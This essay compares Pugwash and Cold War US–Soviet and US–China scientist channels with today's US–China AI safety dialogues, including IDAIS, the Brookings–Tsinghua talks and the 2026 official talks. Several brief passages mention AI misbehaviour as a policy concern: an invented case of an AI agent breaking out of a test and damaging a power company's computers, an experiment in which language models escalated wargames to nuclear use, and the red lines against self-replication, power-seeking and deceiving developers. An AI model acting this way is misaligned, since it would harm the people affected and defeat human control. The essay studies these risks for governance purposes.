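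The charge was also historically backwards, since American scientists had spent much of the 1960s persuading Soviet colleagues at Pugwash that missile defences were dangerous.

Supporters had a better argument when they said that Moscow would not object so strongly to SDI if the programme was bound to fail. The UCS answered that cautious Soviet planners had to take American programmes seriously, and would respond with an expensive build-up of weapons that left both countries less safe. This is plausible, but Soviet leaders would have reacted in much the same way if they feared that American technology might succeed, so their hostility could not show who was right.

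### Did partisanship cost access?

Scientists had already lost their best route to the President when Richard Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. Some current and former members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and Garwin had testified against the airliner in Congress while he was on the committee. Nixon's decision is good evidence that public dissent could lead to scientists losing access. It is weaker evidence about partisanship, because dissenters from his own party could have angered Nixon just as much.

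Reagan relied on his science adviser, George Keyworth, and listened to enthusiasts such as Teller. He announced SDI's goal in a speech before the Pentagon's panels had studied whether it was possible, so even a physicist who had never signed a petition had little chance to advise against it beforehand.

Some prominent critics kept a surprising amount of access at lower levels. Weisskopf was among the President's guests for the 1983 speech, although Teller complained that Weisskopf seemed to disapprove before Reagan had finished. Bethe discussed missile defence with Livermore's scientists in a classified meeting that February and planned to return two years later. Garwin served on an Army panel about countermeasures, and he and Kurt Gottfried, another UCS author, had repeated contact with the government's study team. Officials evidently still wanted these men's technical opinions, even if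 they did not want their policy advice.

SDI's supporters were often as committed as its opponents. Teller and Wood campaigned hard for the program and kept their access, which suggests that the White House did not exclude scientists simply for being partisan. According to Pugwash's July 1988 newsletter, Roy Woodruff, a manager at Livermore, resigned his post in protest because he thought the two men were giving senior officials unjustifiably optimistic reports about laser weapons.

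Access to the White House therefore seems to have depended mainly on agreement with the President. But advocacy also gave officials a respectable reason to ignore their critics. In 1985 the Secretary of State, George Shultz, rebuked brilliant scientists for promoting political ideas that were "neither responsible nor particularly brilliant". He could say this without discussing technical questions such as boost phases or decoys. The UCS panel's mistake about satellites would have been embarrassing in any case, but its members' known opposition made the rest of their work easy to dismiss too.

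Campaigning that annoyed the White House could be useful to a senator who needed arguments against the President's budget. Sweet reported in Physics Today in November 1985 that science lobbyists had helped persuade Congress to limit tests of anti-satellite weapons in 1983 and 1984.

### Influence in Moscow

American scientists who had little influence on Reagan found Mikhail Gorbachev's government more receptive. Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Catalysts of Change* (2006), studied how Velikhov and American colleagues arranged for American seismologists to install instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986. After resisting on-site monitoring for decades, the Soviet government accepted it from private American citizens.

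In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a sweeping disarmament agreement at Reykjavik, but Gorbachev made the whole agreement conditional on confining SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Some Soviet and American scientists advised Moscow to separate missile cuts from the dispute over SDI. If cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI, as Velikhov's committee believed, the Soviet Union could safely reduce its missiles without waiting for Reagan to give up the programme.

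Sakharov made this argument at a forum in Moscow in February 1987, less than two months after his return from exile. Rotblat and Kaplan were on the international committee that called the forum, as Hodgkin noted in her speech that June. Two weeks after the forum, Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista credits scientists' networks, including Pugwash, with helping prepare the way for the treaty.

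The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced Gorbachev, but he had other reasons to change course. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged him to separate the issues that month, the Soviet economy was in trouble, and Reykjavik had shown that Reagan would not trade SDI away. The scientists probably made the decision easier by giving Soviet leaders reason to think SDI was not an urgent threat.

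The Federation of American Scientists claimed influence over what followed. It said Soviet negotiators took up a proposal resembling one by its analyst John Pike, which would allow tests of space lasers up to an agreed brightness. It also saw its own tactics in Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's offer to halve strategic weapons if the ABM Treaty survived. The federation had an obvious interest in finding its ideas in Soviet proposals, and similar wording does not prove that Soviet officials took them from American scientists.

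Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and SDI continued.

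## Chinese and American scientists before AI

Chinese scientists attended Pugwash from its first conference in 1957, stayed away after 1960, and returned in 1985. In 1988 Chinese and American scientists began private talks about nuclear weapons, and in the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear materials. These contacts are the closest precedents for today's talks between American and Chinese scientists about AI. The private talks and laboratory work are a useful comparison with Pugwash because the scientists involved did not campaign in public.

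### Zhou Peiyuan and the long absence

The Chinese government took control of the country's dealings with Pugwash before the first conference. According to a review of the historian Gordon Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2022), Foreign Ministry officials discussed Russell's 1955 appeal at length and drafted replies in the name of the geologist Li Siguang, but Li never answered Russell.

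The physicist Zhou Peiyuan, who had a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, attended the first conference and was the only Chinese participant at the second and fourth. Barrett's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's 2020 book shows that foreign affairs officials selected Zhou, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards. In an earlier article, *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (2018), Barrett writes that senior Communist Party officials set the delegates' aims, which included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and showing solidarity with Moscow. Zhou still had some freedom to make his own contacts, including Leo Szilard.

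Officials in Beijing had already turned against Pugwash by the time Zhou led a delegation to the Moscow conference in 1960. They thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated it, and sent the delegation mainly to keep up an appearance of unity with the Soviet Union. Zhou endorsed their view, although Barrett suspects he was following the political mood. After Moscow, Beijing did not answer Pugwash's invitations.

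Pugwash's break with Cyrus Eaton, meant to protect its reputation in America, further damaged its reputation in Beijing. Chinese officials liked Eaton's attacks on American policy towards China, and in 1962 they were still citing the attempts to distance Pugwash from him as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, which made its absence from Pugwash more serious. In 1965 Dorothy Hodgkin, who did not yet hold office in Pugwash, helped to plan a small meeting in Ghana. She had visited China in 1959, and her husband worked for Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah. The Ghana Academy of Sciences would organise it, and nobody would use the name Pugwash. A coup overthrew Nkrumah in February 1966 and ended the plan. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway, because its officials would have known who was behind the invitation and would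 not have wanted to discuss Vietnam or the Chinese bomb with scientists from the other nuclear powers.

Hodgkin met Zhou again in Beijing in 1972 and became president of Pugwash three years later. Letters to Zhou passed through officials, so his Pugwash colleagues needed to see him in person. In July 1979 they arranged for Martin Kaplan to meet him, as if by chance, in the canteen of CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. Zhou took Kaplan aside, supposedly to explain that he was too busy to meet. In less than eight minutes, he told Kaplan that China's return to Pugwash would cause great difficulties for now, but that it might soon come back to one of the large conferences.

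One difficulty was the hostility between Beijing and Moscow. After China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, Moisey Markov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, told Pugwash's leaders that the ideology of China's rulers contradicted the organisation's goals. He wanted them to appeal to the Chinese government. The leaders were wary of taking sides and instead proposed a meeting of scientists from the countries involved. The meeting never took place because the Chinese and Vietnamese set incompatible conditions.

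Zhou and Hodgkin had kept in touch for years, but the Chinese government decided when he could take part in Pugwash. He finally led a delegation to the 1985 conference in Campinas, Brazil. The delegation included a physicist who had worked on China's hydrogen bomb and a representative of an organisation linked to the Party. China's relations with Moscow had begun to improve, and the government was promoting its commitment to peace ahead of a United Nations peace year in 1986. Zhou then joined the Pugwash Council, and in 1991 Pugwash held its annual conference in Beijing.

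### The Academy's closed talks

The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980 for talks with Soviet scientists. In 1988 its chairman, the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, was also advising the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing. In *Controlled Exchanges*, the historian Zuoyue Wang (2019) reconstructs from Panofsky's diary how Panofsky used that connection to start similar talks with the Chinese.

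On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The only other American was an undergraduate he had recruited to take notes. Panofsky explained that his committee's meetings with Soviet scientists produced no communiqués, joint statements or public reports, but that the committee kept the American government fully informed. He contrasted this with Pugwash, which he said also had "a public relations purpose".

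The first question was who paid for the committee, and Panofsky answered that private foundations did. One of the Chinese participants pointed out that the Chinese group would need government money, so its members would not be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky acknowledged the difference but said informal talks would still be valuable if both sides could report them to their governments. This arrangement was more candid than Pugwash's rule that participants spoke only as individuals, because nobody had to pretend that the two sides were equally free.

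The decision to continue lay largely with Zhu Guangya, who helped run China's nuclear weapons programme and had not come to the meeting. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate who had gone to the United States with Zhu as a student in 1946, arranged for Panofsky and Zhu to have lunch. Zhu promised to do his best, but he had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

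Formal talks opened in Beijing that October, with six Chinese specialists. One of them, Hu Side, later recalled that they reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. State Department staff had briefed the Americans before they left, but nobody appears to have supervised them as closely. In 1991 the Chinese side became a standing body, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, which Zhu chaired and whose members all worked for the government.

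During the October sessions the Chinese mostly kept to general proposals, but in private several told the Americans that their government had softened its conditions for joining arms control negotiations. China's official position was that the two superpowers first had to make deep cuts in their arsenals and stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The private remarks were probably an official feeler, since Zhu was following the talks so closely.

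Wang describes an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, published in 2008, as a direct achievement of the talks. The talks' influence on policy is harder to establish. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. Richard Garwin, a member of the American committee, counted the signing of the test ban among the talks' results. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, or those for civilian purposes. One Chinese participant, the physicist He Zuoxiu, did change his mind about these explosions, but he said he did so because he had come to see the pollution as unacceptable, not because of Panofsky's arguments. Without fuller access to Chinese archives, historians can't tell which account better explains the government's decision.

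The talks may also have helped China's weapons designers. Zhu and his colleagues used what they knew about international arms control to advise their government on building weapons as well as limiting them. When they saw in 1992 that Washington was moving towards a complete test ban, they persuaded the government to speed up its tests. They had done much the same in 1986, before they met Panofsky's committee, so they evidently did not need the talks to do this. But an American sceptic could reasonably have asked whether the talks had made China's preparations easier.

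Meetings planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently did not happen, most likely because the Academy's exchanges with China stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. The two groups met again in California in October 1991. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* still lists the talks as ongoing.

### Visits between weapons laboratories

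Los Alamos had been in contact with Chinese nuclear scientists since 1978. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, attributes much of this contact to Yang Fujia in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Yang was a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to the weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for his former colleagues to analyse.

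Five Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990. Two were weapons scientists from Los Alamos, and the other three were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker says the Chinese knew this. The Foreign Service Journal's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* reports that what such visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese explosions more precisely. American intelligence therefore also benefited from scientific contact, though not through theft, since the Chinese had chosen to let the visitors in.

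In February 1994 Chinese visitors to the American laboratories asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the Lop Nur visit, and the Department of Energy refused. Hecker went to China the next month because he worried about the security of its nuclear materials. At one institute in Beijing he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

A formal exchange programme soon followed. The State Department requested it in July 1994, according to Prindle (1998) in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. American laboratories supplied sensors and computers for a joint demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material. The programme was separate from the Academy's talks, but Garwin said those talks had brought experts from the two countries' laboratories together for the first time. Some people took part in more than one channel, including Du Xiangwan, a senior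 figure in China's weapons academy, who joined the Academy's talks, attended Pugwash seminars in Beijing and discussed cooperation with Hecker.

### The Cox Report

In July 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two American space companies had illegally helped China's missile programme. The committee became better known for its charges of nuclear espionage. In its 1999 report, the committee accused China of using the laboratory exchanges to obtain classified information about nuclear weapons, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The Chinese government denied stealing nuclear secrets.

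Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, of giving China the design of an American warhead. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999. Prosecutors never charged him with spying for China, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised for the way the government had held him. The exchange programme ended in 1999, amid the controversy over Lee and the Cox Report.

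The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted that outside experts and even members of the committee questioned the report's charges and conclusions. A technical reply, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, disputes the suggestion that weapons scientists had met without proper supervision. It says the programme had elaborate controls from the beginning, and that suspending it just as it was starting to produce results set back arms control. Hecker objects more broadly to the belief that China built its arsenal mainly through "grand theft", which he thinks underestimates Chinese scientists.

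These criticisms answer some of the charges better than others. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967, years before its scientists began visiting American laboratories, so it could design nuclear weapons without those visits. Its later warheads may still have benefited from espionage. Controls make a leak less likely but don't rule one out, and Hecker was defending cooperation he had helped to build. But the committee's critics were right that contact with Chinese weapons scientists was weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the American government had set up the programme to create such contact.

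The laboratory scientists issued no declarations about disarmament and worked on a technical problem at their own government's request, but they still came under suspicion. Public advocacy therefore cannot be the only reason politicians come to distrust such contacts. The comparison with Pugwash is imperfect because many of the Americans in the laboratories knew secrets that would have been valuable to China, which gave Congress a reason to worry that did not apply to most Pugwash participants. The Academy's talks were as quiet as the laboratory exchanges but took place outside the laboratories, and they continued after 1999, so the laboratories' secrets probably mattered more than how much publicity the scientists sought.

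The Cox Report also had a lasting effect in Beijing. Wang cites a 2017 article in *Science* reporting that the Chinese government would not agree to broader work on nuclear arms control until the United States apologized for the Cox Report and acknowledged that past cooperation had been legal, which Congress refused to do.

Other unofficial talks faded without a scandal. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on nuclear discussions between American and Chinese experts. CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory, reports that the agency withdrew in 2019, after Chinese participation fell and Americans grew frustrated that Beijing would not agree to official talks.

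In December 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that congressional investigators were again accusing the Department of Energy of research ties that helped China's nuclear weapons complex. Official cooperation on nuclear security had broken down by then, but some experts were still meeting. In July 2026 NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, held unofficial talks with two Chinese organisations near Beijing, at a nuclear security centre the Chinese and American governments had opened together ten years earlier.

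## Scientist dialogues between the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of advanced AI in two main unofficial settings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) publish a statement after each meeting, much as Pugwash did. The Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing hold private talks on AI and national security. Since May 2026 the two governments have also agreed to hold official talks. This gives the experts officials to advise, but those officials can now also question each other directly.

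### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, joined them later.

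Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first meeting with FAR.AI, an American research organisation, and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the dialogues (FAR.AI, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). The forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella and is now an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Packard Foundation, an American charity and one of the funders, lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

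The participants have issued five statements:

- Oxford, 2023: Governments should make developers register the most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- Beijing, 2024: No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. The scientists called these limits "red lines".
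- Venice, 2024: States should prepare for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their systems are safe, and pay for independent research on checking such claims, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).
- Shanghai, 2025: Scientists again called for red lines, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that they met alongside the World AI Conference.
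- London, 2026: The declaration deals with, among other dangers, people losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

The scientists in Venice were more specific than participants at most Pugwash conferences. Under the scheme described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, each developer would have to demonstrate to the authorities in its own country that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body would set standards for these demonstrations, and governments could eventually refuse market access to companies from countries that did not comply. The scientists thought states would have to go further in the long run.

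This is advocacy in Roger Pielke's sense, and the current American government rejects what the scientists advocate. President Donald Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. An official in Washington who agrees with him would have little reason to consult the Venice statement, even if he respected its signatories.

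The dialogues seem to have better connections in Beijing. Tsinghua is a state university. The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, "including China", used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. He named no regulation and no official who had read the statements, and the organisers had an obvious reason to publish the compliment. Concordia AI gives somewhat firmer evidence of access. Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned the same conference that people might lose control of systems that can improve themselves.

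The two most famous Western participants, Bengio and Hinton, both work in Canada. They can speak to the American public as easily as anyone, but neither has a post in Washington like the one Jerome Wiesner took up after the 1960 Moscow conference.

Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that co-hosted the Venice meeting, and its article presents IDAIS as a successor to Pugwash. The article credits Pugwash with influencing much the same treaties as Pugwash's own history does. The evidence for most of those claims is thin, so a sponsor who expects IDAIS to influence a similar list of treaties will probably be disappointed.

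### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are older, and their participants are mostly specialists in security and foreign policy. Two American participants, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, that the talks had been going for seven years. Both are former officials, and Edelman said Hass more or less ran Xi Jinping's previous state visit to the United States. Their Chinese counterpart at the conference was Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center's founder, Fu Ying, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

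Edelman said the participants try to reduce the risk of an unintended war, and also discuss how criminals or terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He said they produce ideas about where the two countries' policies might overlap, rather than policies. Serving officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study, so outsiders can do this work for them. The governments keep what Edelman called "total deniability", and can adopt a suggestion or ignore it.

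By this description, the talks are the kind of unofficial channel Rotblat had in mind in 1967, but they have no equivalent of the Vienna Declaration. Edelman attributes their survival to "mutual interest" and does not claim that the two sides trust each other. Mutual interest is a more modest foundation than Pugwash's belief that scientists could set aside their national loyalties, and is harder to discredit.

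The talks' achievements are hard to judge. Hass said progress was "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to go nowhere and others that moved a long way. Neither man named an idea that a government had taken up. They may have had nothing to name, but announcing a success would also break the promise of deniability that makes officials willing to listen. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the accounts of participants who have spent seven years on the talks.

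### Other channels

Singapore has provided a third meeting place. Researchers from China and the United States both contributed to its first international statement of research priorities in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed in July, includes methods for evaluating a system, checking that it works as its designers specified, and assessing the risk of losing control of it. Such a research agenda requires much less of governments than the Venice statement does, and even an official who opposes all regulation could want to know how to test a model.

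Foreign researchers can also approach the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions formed as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards it as a partner for work on catastrophic risks and a source of insight into Chinese policy.

| | IDAIS | Brookings–Tsinghua | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Meetings of senior scientists, with a public statement | Private talks among policy experts | Published research agenda |
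| Money | Includes $450,000 from the Packard Foundation, 2025–26 | Brookings cites "a diverse array of funders" for its work as a whole | Singapore's AI Safety Institute publishes the report |
| American official links | Few obvious ones | Former White House officials | Varies with the contributors |
| Chinese official links | State university; Zhang says Beijing uses the statements | State university; centre founded by a former vice-minister | Varies with the contributors |
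| Main role | Advocate | Source of ideas for both governments | Technical adviser |

### Geneva, 2024

Officials from the two countries first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, explains that they came with different purposes. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a specialised discussion of risk. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the other side, with support from technical agencies, and seems to have regarded the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations.

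The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on advanced chip sales. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, since they had not even agreed on what to discuss.

That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with this agreement. If so, the meeting was more useful than it looked. But neither government gave up anything by agreeing, because neither had proposed letting a computer launch its missiles. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for more than a year.

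### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader aim, saying that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

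Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, officials held them in September during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handle economic relations, have led the effort. This gives the AI talks powerful sponsors, but it also ties them to tariffs and farm exports, so a dispute over soya beans could delay a discussion of how to test AI models.

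Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. The White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and would create a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, by the American account, the leaders also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announces the same dialogue and channel but refers to "artificial intelligence" throughout.

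What both announcements left out matters more than their difference in vocabulary. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has broken out of a test and damaged computers at a Chinese power company. Washington could send a warning, but Chinese officials might suspect a cover story for a deliberate attack. They would want evidence, such as the system's logs, which the company might regard as a trade secret and the American government as a security risk. Officials would find it much easier to agree on what counts as an incident and what evidence to share before an emergency than during one.

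### Shenzhen and after

Before leaving for China in November, Bessent told a New York audience that the new dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had understood the promised November exchange to be this meeting. If so, the exchange was not a session of specialists. The leaders spoke for about an hour and also had trade and Taiwan to discuss.

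The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA, an American government broadcaster, reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning the armed forces.

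The public evidence for the military commitment is an American minister's summary on television. The commitment covers much more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, since a commander who approves a list of targets a computer drew up ten seconds earlier has been "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, officers under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

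Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

### Have the unofficial talks influenced the official ones?

Several measures the governments agreed to in 2026 resemble earlier proposals from experts. Noema reports that the scientists in Venice asked for incident reporting in 2024. According to Concordia AI, Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" in May 2026 and instead recommended narrow steps, including communication about AI incidents and technical exchanges on how to evaluate models. Bessent described both six months later. Xiao also warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack, a misunderstanding the new channel could prevent.

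The order of events fits the idea that the experts influenced the governments, but nothing public shows who carried the proposals to Bessent or He. A simpler explanation is that officials could have arrived at the same list without ever hearing of Brookings or IDAIS. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so an emergency channel is an obvious thing for rival governments to want. When Bessent explained the talks in May, he pointed to the sudden improvement in American models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos.

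The experts' more demanding suggestions have so far had less success. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. He wanted the two governments to turn the Lima statement into detailed rules and extend it to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, extended the principle to other weapons but didn't add any rules or countries.

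Scientific reports may affect the Chinese debate more than the dialogues do. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy institute in Beijing, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear and biological crises. The essay cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, on how quickly the technology was improving. The citation shows Chinese policy analysts using an international group's findings, but the report is separate from IDAIS, and they could have read it without any dialogue.

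### Suspicions on both sides

Hass says he has met scepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it. The usual objection is that people without official positions cannot commit anybody to anything. Edelman answers that they aren't supposed to, and that a Track II dialogue can never claim better access than official talks. This is a sound defence of private discussions among former officials, but a weaker one of a group that publishes demands, because famous scientists who sign a public statement are trying to pressure governments as well as offer them ideas.

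Chinese commentators worry that American talk of safety conceals an attempt to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the September talks emerged in July, state media and other commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected it to tighten restrictions on China whatever the outcome. Their view gained some support on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department limited Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

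Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai put the worry more carefully in May. She supports cooperation, including exchanges on testing and reporting incidents, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also thought a few technological powers should not govern AI without other countries. IDAIS is less exposed to this objection than the official talks, because Chinese scientists helped found it and write its red lines. But a system of inspections and market penalties could still look like containment to Beijing if American companies remained ahead and American experts designed the tests.

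The American version of the argument is about the race with China. Trump told Fox News in May that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, though he wanted some. Bessent has said that the United States must keep its lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using for cyberattacks. Someone who thinks this way can oppose the limits Bengio and Yao ask for without doubting their honesty, if he believes the limits would slow American laboratories more than Chinese ones.

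Critics have also accused prominent participants of alarmism. In October 2023, the month of the first dialogue, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to shape regulation in their own favour. He told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun was not writing about IDAIS, and his employer, which gave its models away, also had an interest in the outcome. But his argument applies to some of what IDAIS has proposed, since a large company can much more easily afford to register its models and prove them safe than a small one.

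The alarm has since spread to Meta, LeCun's former company. On 22 November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" people staying in control of vastly superior machines. Such fears are now harder to dismiss as the eccentricity of a few professors. But a warning from an AI executive is unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects the companies of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules.

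Fear of espionage in the chip industry could easily make an American employer more reluctant to send a researcher to Shanghai.

Safety discussions carry some risk of leaks. A researcher who explains how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers may have to describe how her company trains it, and a listener could use the explanation to build a better model. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) examined the risks of such meetings as well as the benefits, the same month Heide was helping to launch IDAIS. Cai also warned against excessive caution, saying that governments should not use AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting scientific exchange.

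## Which of Pugwash's costs carry over to AI dialogues

Supporters of scientist dialogues on AI often point to Pugwash as a precedent. Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, opened his 2024 article on the Venice meeting with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. He thinks AI, much like nuclear weapons, has divided the scientists who created it, and who fear it most, from others who develop it for their own purposes or profit. In his view, only "disinterested scientists" who know AI from the inside can correct this.

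*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes a more modest comparison. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, want AI researchers to help lead arms control research, and they cite Pugwash as a famous example of scientists helping to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear arms control as their model partly because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements that each could check.

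The comparison with Pugwash works best when two rival governments share a danger, scientists know things about it that officials need, officials have few other ways to talk to each other, and both governments will listen to what scientists tell them privately. All of this was roughly true in 1957, but much less of it is true of AI.

### How far the comparison holds

Nobody in either government in 1957 doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. The worst dangers of AI are harder to demonstrate. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play the leaders of rival countries. All five tended to escalate the conflicts, and most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to keep such models out of command posts, but a sceptic can object that the models were only playing a game.

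Nuclear scientists could also settle some disputes by measurement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody can yet examine an AI model and show, in a way experts generally accept, that it won't do something harmful.

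AI scientists know things that officials don't, but much of the most important knowledge belongs to companies. Governments built the bomb, whereas companies build the leading AI systems and compete to sell them. A professor who helped invent the underlying methods may know little about a model that a company finished last month. The people who do know about that model have salaries, and often shares, that depend on it. Gardels wants scientists who are both disinterested and familiar with the technology from the inside, and such scientists are becoming hard to find.

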